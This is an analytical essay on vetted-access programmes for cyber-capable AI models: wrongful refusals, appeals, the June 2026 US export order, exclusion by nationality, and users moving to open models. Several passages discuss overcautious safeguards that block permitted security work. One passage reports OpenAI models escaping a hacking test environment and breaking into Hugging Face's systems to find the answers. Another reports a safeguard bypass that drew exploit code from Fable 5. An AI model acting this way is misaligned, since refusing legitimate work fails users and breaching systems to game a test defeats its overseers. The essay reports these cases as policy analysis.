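A developer might limit second attempts because they admit more impostors as well as more legitimate users. Suppose 1,000 legitimate users and 100 impostors apply, and the check wrongly refuses 5% of the legitimate users and wrongly admits 10% of the impostors. It refuses 50 legitimate users and 90 impostors, and admits 10 impostors. If everyone refused tries again with the same odds, about 48 of the 50 legitimate users get in, but the number of impostors admitted rises from 10 to about 19.

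These figures assume that attempts are independent. Retries correct random errors, but if the system can't read a particular kind of document, or has stored the wrong status for an account, a legitimate applicant will fail every time. The only remedy may then be an appeal to someone who can look at the case and consider other evidence. Appeals take more staff time than retries, and they also carry a security risk because reviewers can be fooled too.

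In July, Anthropic acknowledged in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". It asked applicants to check that they were signed in to the right organisation and that the program covered their work. If they still thought something was wrong, they could use a form to report it or appeal. The admission did Anthropic little harm and was useful to refused testers, who could learn from it that their refusal might be a mistake.

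Anthropic's current guide contains neither the admission nor the form. It still warns approved users that the safeguards may block permitted work, but refused applicants now have to wait seven days and reapply. Anthropic recommends reapplying if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. This suits a small testing firm that forgot to include a certificate, but it works less well for an applicant whose good evidence was misjudged, because she has nothing new to send. Applicants also can't edit or cancel an application after submitting it, so someone who notices a mistake a minute later has to wait for the decision.

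Anthropic's seven-day rule is still more predictable than OpenAI's process. A refused applicant knows when she can try again and, for the lowest tier, that Anthropic aims to answer within two days. With OpenAI, she has to return to the page to find out whether she can try again.

OpenAI tells organisations to ask their account team, which individual users do not have, whether they are eligible and whether their access has been set up. An account manager may not be able to change a decision, but can find the right department and notice that a form has been lost. In the August threads, one individual user described a support bot that passed the ticket to a human agent, and others wrote that they were still waiting for a reply.

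Members can also lose their approval later, even when the system works as intended. OpenAI may withdraw individual access if the user turns off the required account security, no longer has a qualifying physical key on the account, or moves to an ineligible plan. Correcting the problem doesn't restore access automatically. If the cause was account security, the user has to verify her identity again, and OpenAI may refuse her this time. The rule protects accounts from thieves, but it also means that a freelance tester who cancels her subscription during a quiet month could lose her approval and not get it back. OpenAI could avoid this by pausing the approval of a member whose plan lapses, as long as her identity and account security haven't changed.

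In its guide, Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The guide includes no promise of a warning or a hearing first. Immediate suspension makes sense when someone may be attacking a hospital, but the developer could still hear the user's side afterwards.

A mistaken block on a single request is easier to contest than a refused application. Claude Code users can run a feedback command, Claude app users can mark the fallback reply with a thumbs-down, and API customers have an appeal form. Anthropic also asks Opus 5 users to report legitimate security work that keeps falling back to another model, and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. OpenAI lets approved members contact support about an unexpected block, but warns them not to send secrets, targets or a third party's confidential data. These reports mainly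 help future users, since they can improve a classifier without unblocking the work that prompted them. Developers should therefore tell people whether a form is an appeal or only collects feedback.

### What a developer can safely explain

The usual argument for withholding the reasons for a refusal is that they help impostors. A criminal who learns that the system rejected him because of his device can borrow another one. This argument is sound, though limited. OpenAI's help page doesn't give this or any other reason for keeping the details of its checks secret.

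Anthropic has made a closely related argument about its safeguards. When it agreed in June to make Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research visible, it told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In a statement reproduced in the online discussion *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around. It expected to block more harmless requests to keep them robust while it improved its classifiers. Anthropic accepted these extra refusals for legitimate users because it decided that hiding the limits was worse.

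The risk of explaining a refusal depends largely on how hard it is to fake the remedy. If OpenAI tells an applicant that she needs a physical security key, an impostor given the same reason has to buy one too, and the key makes the account harder to steal without being evidence of honesty. If Anthropic tells a firm that it lacks a recognised testing accreditation, a criminal group can't easily fake one, because Anthropic can check the accreditor's register. Developers can give such reasons freely. OpenAI already does so for hardware, and names two models of key that don't currently qualify, the TrustKey T110 and T120.

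Reasons for refusal are more dangerous to disclose when they identify something an impostor can easily change. One forum poster claimed that OpenAI automatically refuses new accounts. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, but if it were true, announcing it would encourage impostors to buy old accounts. Telling refused applicants that their documents looked forged, or that their network address appeared in an earlier fraud, would show a real forger what to change. A developer should withhold those details but could still tell applicants that a person had reviewed their case.

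Feedback on individual applications lets an impostor change one detail at a time and watch the result. A general rule published in advance carries less of this risk because it gives everyone the same information once. In October, Anthropic published five broad kinds of reason for refusing an organisation: the nature of its work, difficulty in confirming who it is, the legal environment it operates in, the customers it ultimately serves, and the demands of the tier it applied for. The list could help a refused firm decide whether better documents would make any difference, and it gave an impostor almost no useful information. Anthropic has since dropped it from the guide, although naming one of the five reasons in a refusal would have been an easy improvement.

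Keeping the rules for approving applications secret also hinders honest applicants more than determined impostors. Someone with twenty stolen identities can work out a hidden rule by submitting twenty slightly different applications, while a legitimate user has one identity and perhaps three attempts. She ends up exchanging theories about devices and account ages with other refused applicants on a forum, and some of what she learns there will be wrong.

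The message that OpenAI's applicants report seeing is vaguer than security requires. It says that either the applicant's identity couldn't be verified or her account is ineligible. A better photograph may fix the first problem, and a different plan the second, or there may be no remedy. OpenAI could tell applicants which problem they have without revealing how it detects forgeries. The message also tells applicants to contact support if they suspect a mistake, but support then tells them it can't change or explain the result.

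### One wrongly refused tester

In this invented example, an independent tester hunts for bugs under a professional name, which she has used on all her accounts, but her passport shows her legal name. She applies as an individual for Daybreak Blue and for Anthropic's Defense Access. Both companies' systems treat the mismatch as a sign that she has borrowed someone else's document, and both wrongly refuse her. The remedies are the ones each company actually offered in early December 2026.

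She applies to Anthropic on a Monday and, if the company meets its target, hears by Wednesday. The refusal doesn't mention her name. The guide suggests checking that she used the right account and applied as an individual, not a business, and she did both. It also advises applicants to check that the name on their evidence matches the person being verified, which makes her suspect that a name mismatch caused the refusal. She can't apply again until the following Wednesday, when she explains her professional name in the description of her work and links to a public page that connects the two names. Anthropic answers on Friday, eleven days after her first application. If she guessed wrong, each further attempt takes another nine days. In July she could have used the appeal form straight away, although Anthropic didn't say how quickly it answered appeals.

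With OpenAI, she has already paid for a subscription and a physical key by the time she verifies her identity. She gets a message that her identity couldn't be verified or her account is ineligible. She can try again, so she submits a clearer photograph of the same passport, but the photograph wasn't the problem and she fails again. Support can't tell her the reason. The steps for individuals don't include a description of her work, where she might have mentioned the two names. In August, the published rules would have made her first refusal final. She now gets a second attempt but has no way of knowing what to change.

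OpenAI's secrecy leads an honest applicant to consider trying another device, as the researcher's colleague did, or opening a new account. An impostor would do the same, so a fraud detection system may well treat both as signs of fraud.

The companies could have prevented both refusals by asking everyone, before they applied, to use their legal name and list any professional names. An impostor would learn very little from this request, since anyone using a stolen passport already knows to copy the name on it. The tester would have corrected her account in a few minutes, and neither company would have needed to consider an appeal.

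## Exclusion by nationality, affiliation and size

The tester with two names lost eleven days at Anthropic, but she could resolve the problem by proving what the company doubted. A developer or government can also exclude her because of her nationality, because she works alone, or because her firm wasn't invited. More evidence doesn't help in those cases. If a rule excludes Canadians and she is Canadian, proving her identity only confirms that the rule applies to her. Even twenty years of authorised work wouldn't help, because the rule doesn't take conduct into account.

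A freelancer excluded for not having a company can register one, but changing nationality takes years and is often impossible. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and The Straits Times ran its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

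Under US export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The order therefore covered a Brazilian engineer on a work visa in Seattle, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. An American working in Berlin may also have needed a licence, because the wording covered foreign destinations as well as foreign people. Only Anthropic could apply for licences, so users who thought they deserved an exception had no way to submit evidence themselves.

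Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not her nationality. Checking nationality at login wouldn't have been enough either. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a customer's internal tools and AI agents may pass requests to a model on behalf of foreign staff. An American company would have had to know the nationality of the people behind each automated request.

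### What worried the government

Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the same letter. He apparently gave no evidence for this risk. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two concerns are related because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a foreign agency that could bypass Fable's safeguards might get some of Mythos's abilities without anyone's approval.

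Anthropic disputed that the bypass was serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence, and described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

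Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but if it is right, a Chinese model could do everything the Amazon researchers had shown, so the order kept none of those capabilities from Chinese intelligence. Officials might answer that a bypass that works on a harmless task suggests others will work on dangerous ones. That is a reasonable worry about Fable 5, although Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to bypasses.

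The government has explained little of its reasoning. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter, because such letters don't require it. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release beforehand. Earlier in the year, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That history made it easy to suspect a political motive, though it doesn't prove one.

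The order's scope is harder to defend than the worry behind it. The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet he applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". The firm also doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally isn't an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau lacked it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to strike down the order.

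### The open letter

On 14 June, a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published a letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the order. It initially had 54 signatories, according to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026). Within days it had 126, including at least 26 current or former security chiefs and 21 chief executives, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

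The signatories argued that finding insecure code is a basic function of any coding assistant and that the bypass had unlocked nothing more offensive than that. They said other models could do the same work and Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, so taking the best tools away from defenders would do more harm than good. They asked the government to assess risks openly and scientifically, enforce its rules fairly, and restrict access no more than public safety required.

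Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, complained that the letter's statements contradicted each other. They are in some tension, since losing Mythos-class models for a few weeks shouldn't hurt defenders much if the models are, as the signatories wrote, "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. But a model can be somewhat better than its rivals without being uniquely good, and a team that loses it halfway through a project has to redo some of the work. The government's case has the same problem, because banning models that have close substitutes protects little.

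In *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), AI Village, a hacker community that helped draft the letter, drew attention to the independent and open-source developers affected, many of whom aren't American. They rely on coding agents to keep up as attackers exploit reported flaws more quickly. An American company that uses a foreign volunteer's library is less safe if the volunteer can't repair it in time, so excluding foreigners can also harm the people the rule is meant to protect. AI Village didn't say how many repairs the suspension delayed.

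### How access returned

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. The table shows who could use each model.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Organisations on a list attached to Lutnick's second letter, once Anthropic had restored their accounts |
| 1 July | General public worldwide | A set of US organisations, with other Glasswing partners still waiting |

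In the second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick exempted the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. About 100 organisations regained access this way, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and Anthropic described them as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

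This replaced a test of nationality with a test of affiliation. A French engineer at a listed American company could now use Mythos 5, while an equally skilled and honest engineer at a French company could not. The government was evidently willing to let an employer answer for its foreign staff, which is some evidence that it didn't need to exclude every foreigner in the first place, although it probably already knew the employers it chose well. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time, so even a listed company couldn't count on keeping its access.

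On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so although the order had singled out foreigners, legitimate users of every nationality returned to a model that refused them more often.

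Other developers have reason to expect similar treatment. Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sobhan (2026) confirms in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked for the restriction. OpenAI called it a short-term step. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they didn't cooperate voluntarily. The government may issue a rule in a private letter to a supplier, in which case the supplier's foreign customers can't read it in advance.

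The episode also gives developers a reason to collect proof of nationality from more users. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality in June, it could have kept serving Americans. But a foreign user who proves her nationality gives the company the information it would need to exclude her next time. Nobody has shown that users withhold their documents for this reason, and a developer could reduce the worry by promising not to keep nationality data it doesn't need. It would still have to obey a valid order, however, so trust in an American developer's reliability depends partly on trust in the American government.

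### Employers and organisation size

Korman also objected to the open letter on the grounds that most defenders would still lack Mythos after the government lifted the order. Anthropic reserved Mythos for members of Project Glasswing, which had grown from a little over 50 organisations in April to about 200 by June, according to SC Media. That was still a tiny share of the organisations that have software to defend.

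When Anthropic moved Glasswing members into Specialized Access in October, it didn't make them reapply for current models, but new applicants have to go through the review with the US government. Unless Anthropic vetted its early members just as thoroughly, a company it didn't invite in April now faces a stricter review than the invited companies did, even if it does the same work.

Individuals can apply only for the lowest tiers of Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes. This affects some independent workers more than others. An open-source maintainer mostly needs to confirm which reported flaws in her code are real, and Anthropic's Defense Access covers that. A freelance researcher who has to write an exploit before a vendor will take her seriously needs a tier she can't enter without an organisation. The rule has a security reason, since an organisation can supply managed devices, an administrator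 and someone to hold responsible. But it uses employment as a proxy for these safeguards, so it excludes careful freelancers along with careless ones.

Permission is also less useful to someone who can't pay for the model. Under Anthropic's October terms, subscribers to the individual Pro plan had to buy usage credits on top of their subscription to use Mythos 5.1. Max subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined.

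Small firms face different limits depending on what they sell. A firm whose own staff test clients' systems can seek approval for that service, but in October Anthropic wasn't yet reviewing applications for products that customers use themselves, such as a vulnerability scanner built on the model. Firms selling such products could only register their interest. A bank can therefore use the model on its own code once approved, while a start-up that sells only a scanner can't use it in its product. Anthropic has some reason for caution, since each customer of such a product becomes an indirect user it hasn't checked. Access also depends on the supplier, as customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, could join only if they had an exemption from data retention, because Bedrock didn't yet support the human review of safety flags that the programme requires. A firm can avoid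 that limit by opening an account with Anthropic directly.

Both developers offer money to smaller defenders. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits in April, months before it and Anthropic announced larger subsidies. The first recipients were the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. OpenAI invited other teams to apply if they had a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. An established maintainer might qualify, but a newcomer would struggle because she needs the tools to build that record. Credits also don't raise anyone's access tier, so they help a maintainer who can't afford the tools more than a researcher who lacks permission to use them.

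The same announcement makes OpenAI's early programme look more like Glasswing than the company's public statements suggested. Of the 17 organisations OpenAI named as members, eight were banks or asset managers, and most of the others were large technology or security companies. But OpenAI was already letting individuals apply, and announcements tend to name the best-known members, so the list is poor evidence of who was admitted.

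### Geography and compelled access

Developers apply their own geographical criteria. In October Anthropic told applicants that it considered the legal environment an organisation operates in and the risks that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access. Compelled access means that a government, or anyone else with power over an approved user, forces that user to share access. An honest user may still have to hand over an account because the law requires it.

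Anthropic treated these criteria as factors in its decision, not as automatic bans, which leaves applicants some room to argue their case. But it didn't name the countries that worried it or explain what would reassure it. A testing firm in Vietnam couldn't tell from the guide whether to spend a week assembling certificates or give up. Even if it proved that it was a real firm with skilled staff, it could hardly have shown what its government would do next year.

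Allied governments have often had better access than their citizens. In April, OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so that they could evaluate it, and several European cybersecurity agencies later joined Daybreak. When American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for the others, including Glasswing's foreign partners. Anthropic's October guide described similar negotiations over which organisations in the United States and abroad would be eligible for the top tier. Approval for a foreign hospital or power company may therefore depend on talks between an American company and American officials in which it has no part.

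### European reactions

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports European reactions to the June order. Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, insisted that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Thorsten Holz, of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, found it striking that one foreign government could cut European companies off from a model overnight. Konrad Rieck, of TU Berlin, concluded that Europe must build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger, of the Oxford Internet Institute, thought Europe couldn't compete with models like these and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

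Röttger's proposal would keep European users in the American programmes but ensure that excluding them would harm the United States. A contract with Anthropic alone wouldn't achieve this, because the company would still have to obey the US government, so the agreement would have to bind that government as well.

Politicians were blunter. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for European affairs, warned that Europe couldn't remain dependent on technology that others design, finance and control, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. The British MP Al Carns complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost access to the model they had been studying, testing and piloting. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so any hospital pilot must have been at a very early stage.

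Most of this anger was aimed at Washington, not Anthropic. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, even told Anthropic's chief executive he was welcome in Paris. This reaction suggests that users may distinguish between a developer that excludes them by choice and one that does so under orders. The evidence is weak, though, because these politicians weren't speaking as users of the model, and several had elections to consider.

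Many of them also held these views before June. The Commission had presented its plans for technological sovereignty only a week earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, a Bulgarian account of reporting by Politico. The order gave them a vivid example to support their argument. These reactions are also all European, so they are weak evidence of opinion in Asia, where some countries are American allies and others are the ones Washington was worried about.

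### The case for group rules

One reason for group rules is that identity can be harder to check abroad. A reviewer in California can look up an American company in a public register and telephone its clients. In some countries the register is out of date or closed to foreigners, the documents are unfamiliar, and the reviewer can't read the references. Vetting then costs more and catches fewer impostors. This justifies asking some applicants for more evidence or taking longer to review them, but not excluding people whose documents are as easy to check as an American's, as those of most Canadian and German applicants are.

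Compelled access is a better argument for exclusion by nationality, because vetting individuals can't prevent it. Suppose a developer admits *n* firms from a country, and each independently has a chance *p* of being forced by its government to share access. The chance that at least one firm is forced to share is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% with ten firms and 63% with a hundred, however honest the firms are. In practice, a government that wants access will pick the easiest target, so the risk may be high even with a few firms. A developer worried about this could admit a small number of firms and monitor them closely, or give none of them access to its most dangerous capabilities.

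However, the argument depends on which government an applicant answers to, and nationality is a poor measure of that. A Chinese citizen who has lived in Munich for twenty years may be pressured through relatives in China, but so may a naturalised American with relatives there, whom the June order didn't cover. An intelligence service can also bribe an American or steal her account. With the June order, a company's own government compelled it to change who had access, so Europeans who accept Anthropic's reasoning about compelled access have some reason to apply it to Anthropic.

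The best argument for a small first group is that its members can fix widely used software before attackers get similar tools. If Apple and Microsoft fix flaws in their operating systems, billions of people benefit without using Mythos themselves, including the researchers Anthropic left out. Fifty organisations could plausibly do more good this way than fifty thousand, because each additional member adds less protection and one more account to steal. This is a reason to choose members by the software they maintain. An organisation's size is a fair guide to how many people depend on its software in the case of operating systems, but a worse one for open-source software, where one unpaid volunteer may maintain a library that thousands of companies use.

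The head-start argument also supports delay, not permanent exclusion. The head start loses its value once the first group has made its repairs, or once attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. A developer that intends the exclusion to be temporary could say at the outset when it will review the policy and what would have to happen before it admits the next group. An independent researcher would still have no way to qualify in the meantime, but she would know how long she had to wait.

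## What blocked users do instead

A researcher who can't join a vetted programme and a tester whose application is pending both still have work to finish. They can rephrase the refused request, apply for vetting, complain, give up the task or use another model. The table shows what each response suggests about the user's trust in the developer, and what the developer can still observe.

| Response | What it suggests about trust | What the developer can still see |
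|---|---|---|
| Rephrases | Depends on whether she adds detail or hides her purpose | Both versions of the request |
| Applies for vetting | She expects a fair decision and careful handling of her documents, or she has no alternative | Her identity, her stated purpose and, if approved, her later requests |
| Complains | She thinks someone might fix the fault | The details she reports |
| Gives up | Very little | A refused request, then nothing |
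| Changes model | She prefers the other model's terms, price or abilities | Only the work she leaves behind |

Rephrasing a request can be honest or deceptive. The tester may add that her target is an isolated copy of the payment system, which gives the model more information for judging the request. Or she may split the job into five harmless-looking pieces and never mention an exploit, as an attacker might.

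An angry complaint to a journalist can still be useful. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, the security veteran Matt Suiche objected that Fable 5 treats a request for secure code as cybersecurity work and switches him to an older model. He suspected that the safeguard reacts to keywords. He may have been wrong about the cause, but Anthropic could check for the fault by sending a few such requests.

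A developer learns little from a user who is refused once and doesn't try again. The user could be an attacker who lost interest, a tester who did the work by hand, or a tester who switched to a model on her own computer. A developer that counts all of these as prevented attacks will overestimate how well its safeguards work. If the tester moves only her sensitive work and keeps using the developer's model for ordinary coding, the developer won't see a cancelled subscription either.

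### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to choose between these responses during an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI models with reduced refusals escaped the environment of an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to find the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July.

Hugging Face had described its defence in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) five days earlier, before anyone had told the company whose models were responsible. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had flagged the break-in. The security team then wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to reconstruct the order of events, find out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

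The team first sent this material to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Models in the student competition had not refused any log analysis, so the contents of these logs, rather than the type of task, probably triggered the safeguards.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The team reported doing in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log on the company's systems. The company advised other defenders to choose and vet a capable local model before they need one. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its feedback to the providers.

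Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on X that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones" (Soni and Singh, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Reuters). Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had a commercial reason to draw that conclusion. But OpenAI's notice confirms that Hugging Face was already using its own open-source models when OpenAI's staff contacted it.

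OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. By then the team had contained the attack and begun the reconstruction, so the approval came too late to prevent the switch. The approval is also poor evidence of how vetting treats an ordinary victim, because OpenAI's own models had caused the damage.

Approval may not have removed the original block. Hugging Face didn't name the models that had blocked it, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. If that is correct, OpenAI gave the company access to different models. OpenAI said it was helping Hugging Face's teams use its models for defence. Those teams may or may not rely on a hosted model in the next attack, but their advice to others suggests that they would at least keep a local one ready.

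### Reasons for switching

Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a switch caused by refusals, and few other cases identify the user. Chris Thompson warned about a drift to open-weight models in his field generally. Suiche complained of being downgraded, which doesn't show that a switch followed.

Some people choose open models for their abilities. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, as an example. A researcher who agreed with Lebovic would have a reason to switch to an open model even if no hosted model had ever refused her requests.

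Confidentiality is another reason to switch to a local model, because a tester doesn't have to trust a developer to safely store descriptions of her client's unrepaired flaws. Hugging Face discovered this benefit after refusals had forced it to switch. Confidentiality may be the main reason for a tester whose contract forbids her to share a client's data, and in that case she wouldn't return even if the classifier made no mistakes.

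Open models are also cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, while the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, an older Claude model cost $12.50 a task, while the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

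UK AISI also points out that no provider can change or withdraw an open model once someone has a copy. Users must have valued that assurance more after June, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone for more than two weeks.

A developer needs to know which of these reasons applies, because each has a different remedy. Fewer wrong refusals or quicker vetting would help with the first. Zero data retention might win back a tester worried about her client's secrets, and lower prices one who is short of money. A developer can do little for someone who wants a model that nobody else can switch off.

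Usage data can't yet separate these groups. Soni and Singh report that GLM-5.2 rose quickly in the usage charts of OpenRouter, a platform through which developers reach many companies' models, but they attribute its popularity to coding ability and low cost. The charts also cover all kinds of work and leave out people who run the model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did. The interviews show that some people feel pushed towards open models, but nobody appears to have published a count of security professionals who switched because of refusals.

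### When switching pays

A blocked user can work out roughly when another model would serve her better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hosted model succeeds on 90% of the tasks it accepts, and a local model accepts everything and succeeds on 70%. If the hosted model refuses a share *r* of her tasks, she completes 0.9 × (1 − *r*) of them. She completes more by switching when *r* is above 1 − 0.7/0.9, or about 22%. She would therefore be better off switching at the 44% refusal rate for system hardening, but not at the 12% overall rate in the student competition.

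Vetting changes how the hosted model compares with a local one. Suppose a user has 200 tasks a year and the hosted model refuses 40% of them. A vetted programme would reduce that to 5%, but the forms, the security key and the waiting would be as bad for her as losing ten completed tasks. She could also send every task to the hosted model first and run the refused ones locally.

| Choice | Completed tasks, less the cost of vetting |
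|---|---|
| Hosted model without vetting | 108 |
| Local model only | 140 |
| Hosted model with vetting | 161 |
| Hosted model without vetting, local model for refused tasks | 164 |
| Hosted model with vetting, local model for refused tasks | 168 |

If she can use only one model, vetting is worthwhile at this volume of work. The benefit shrinks as she does fewer tasks, while applying takes the same effort. With 200 tasks a year, the vetted model is better than the local one if it refuses less than about 17% of her requests. The threshold falls to 11% with 100 tasks and to zero with 50, so an occasional user gains nothing by applying, even if the vetted model would never refuse her.

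The developer may also turn her down. If she would otherwise use only the local model, applying makes sense when her chance of approval is above about 32%. If she already uses both models, vetting gains her only four tasks a year, and her chance of approval needs to be about 71%. Without published approval rates, she can only guess her chance.

If setting up a local model also takes as much work as ten tasks, vetting alone becomes the best choice, with 161 completed tasks against 154 for the unvetted combination and 158 for the vetted one. This makes Hugging Face's advice to prepare a local model in advance awkward for developers, because a team that follows it has already done the setup work and has much less reason to apply.

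The combination assumes that refusals come immediately and that the local model does as well on refused tasks as on others. A refusal halfway through a long job would waste more of the user's time, and the refused tasks may be harder. If the assumptions are roughly right, most blocked users will divide their work between the developer's model and the local one, and stay customers. The developer will then no longer see the 80 tasks it was worried about, only the 120 it would have allowed anyway.

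Cisco Talos says most security teams can't realistically run frontier-class models in-house because of the computing power, staff and research required. It wants teams to use their records of refusals to plan how they would keep working. Those records would also let teams measure *r*.

### How far behind open models are

The other numbers in the calculation depend on how good the local model is. Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, meaning how long ago the best closed models performed as well as an open model does now.

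UK AISI's July 2026 comparison put open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from fewer tests, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), also placed GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6 in its own evaluation.

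Open models have improved since then, but so have closed ones. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack path, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never produced an exploit that let an attacker run code of their choice, while the best American models did so for 20.

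Estimates of the lag for GLM-5.3, which followed in August, vary with the method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which CAISI belongs to, estimates about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag using an index from the research group Epoch AI. The newest figure is four to six months, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre attributed to UK AISI in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the centre expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

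These comparisons overstate how useful the hosted models are to a blocked user. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability, but an unvetted tester gets the models with those safeguards on. In its standard form, GPT-5.6 Sol completes almost none of OpenAI's advanced test requests, so a weaker model that attempts all of them could easily do better. For easier work, such as sorting Hugging Face's log, a lag of a few months may hardly matter.

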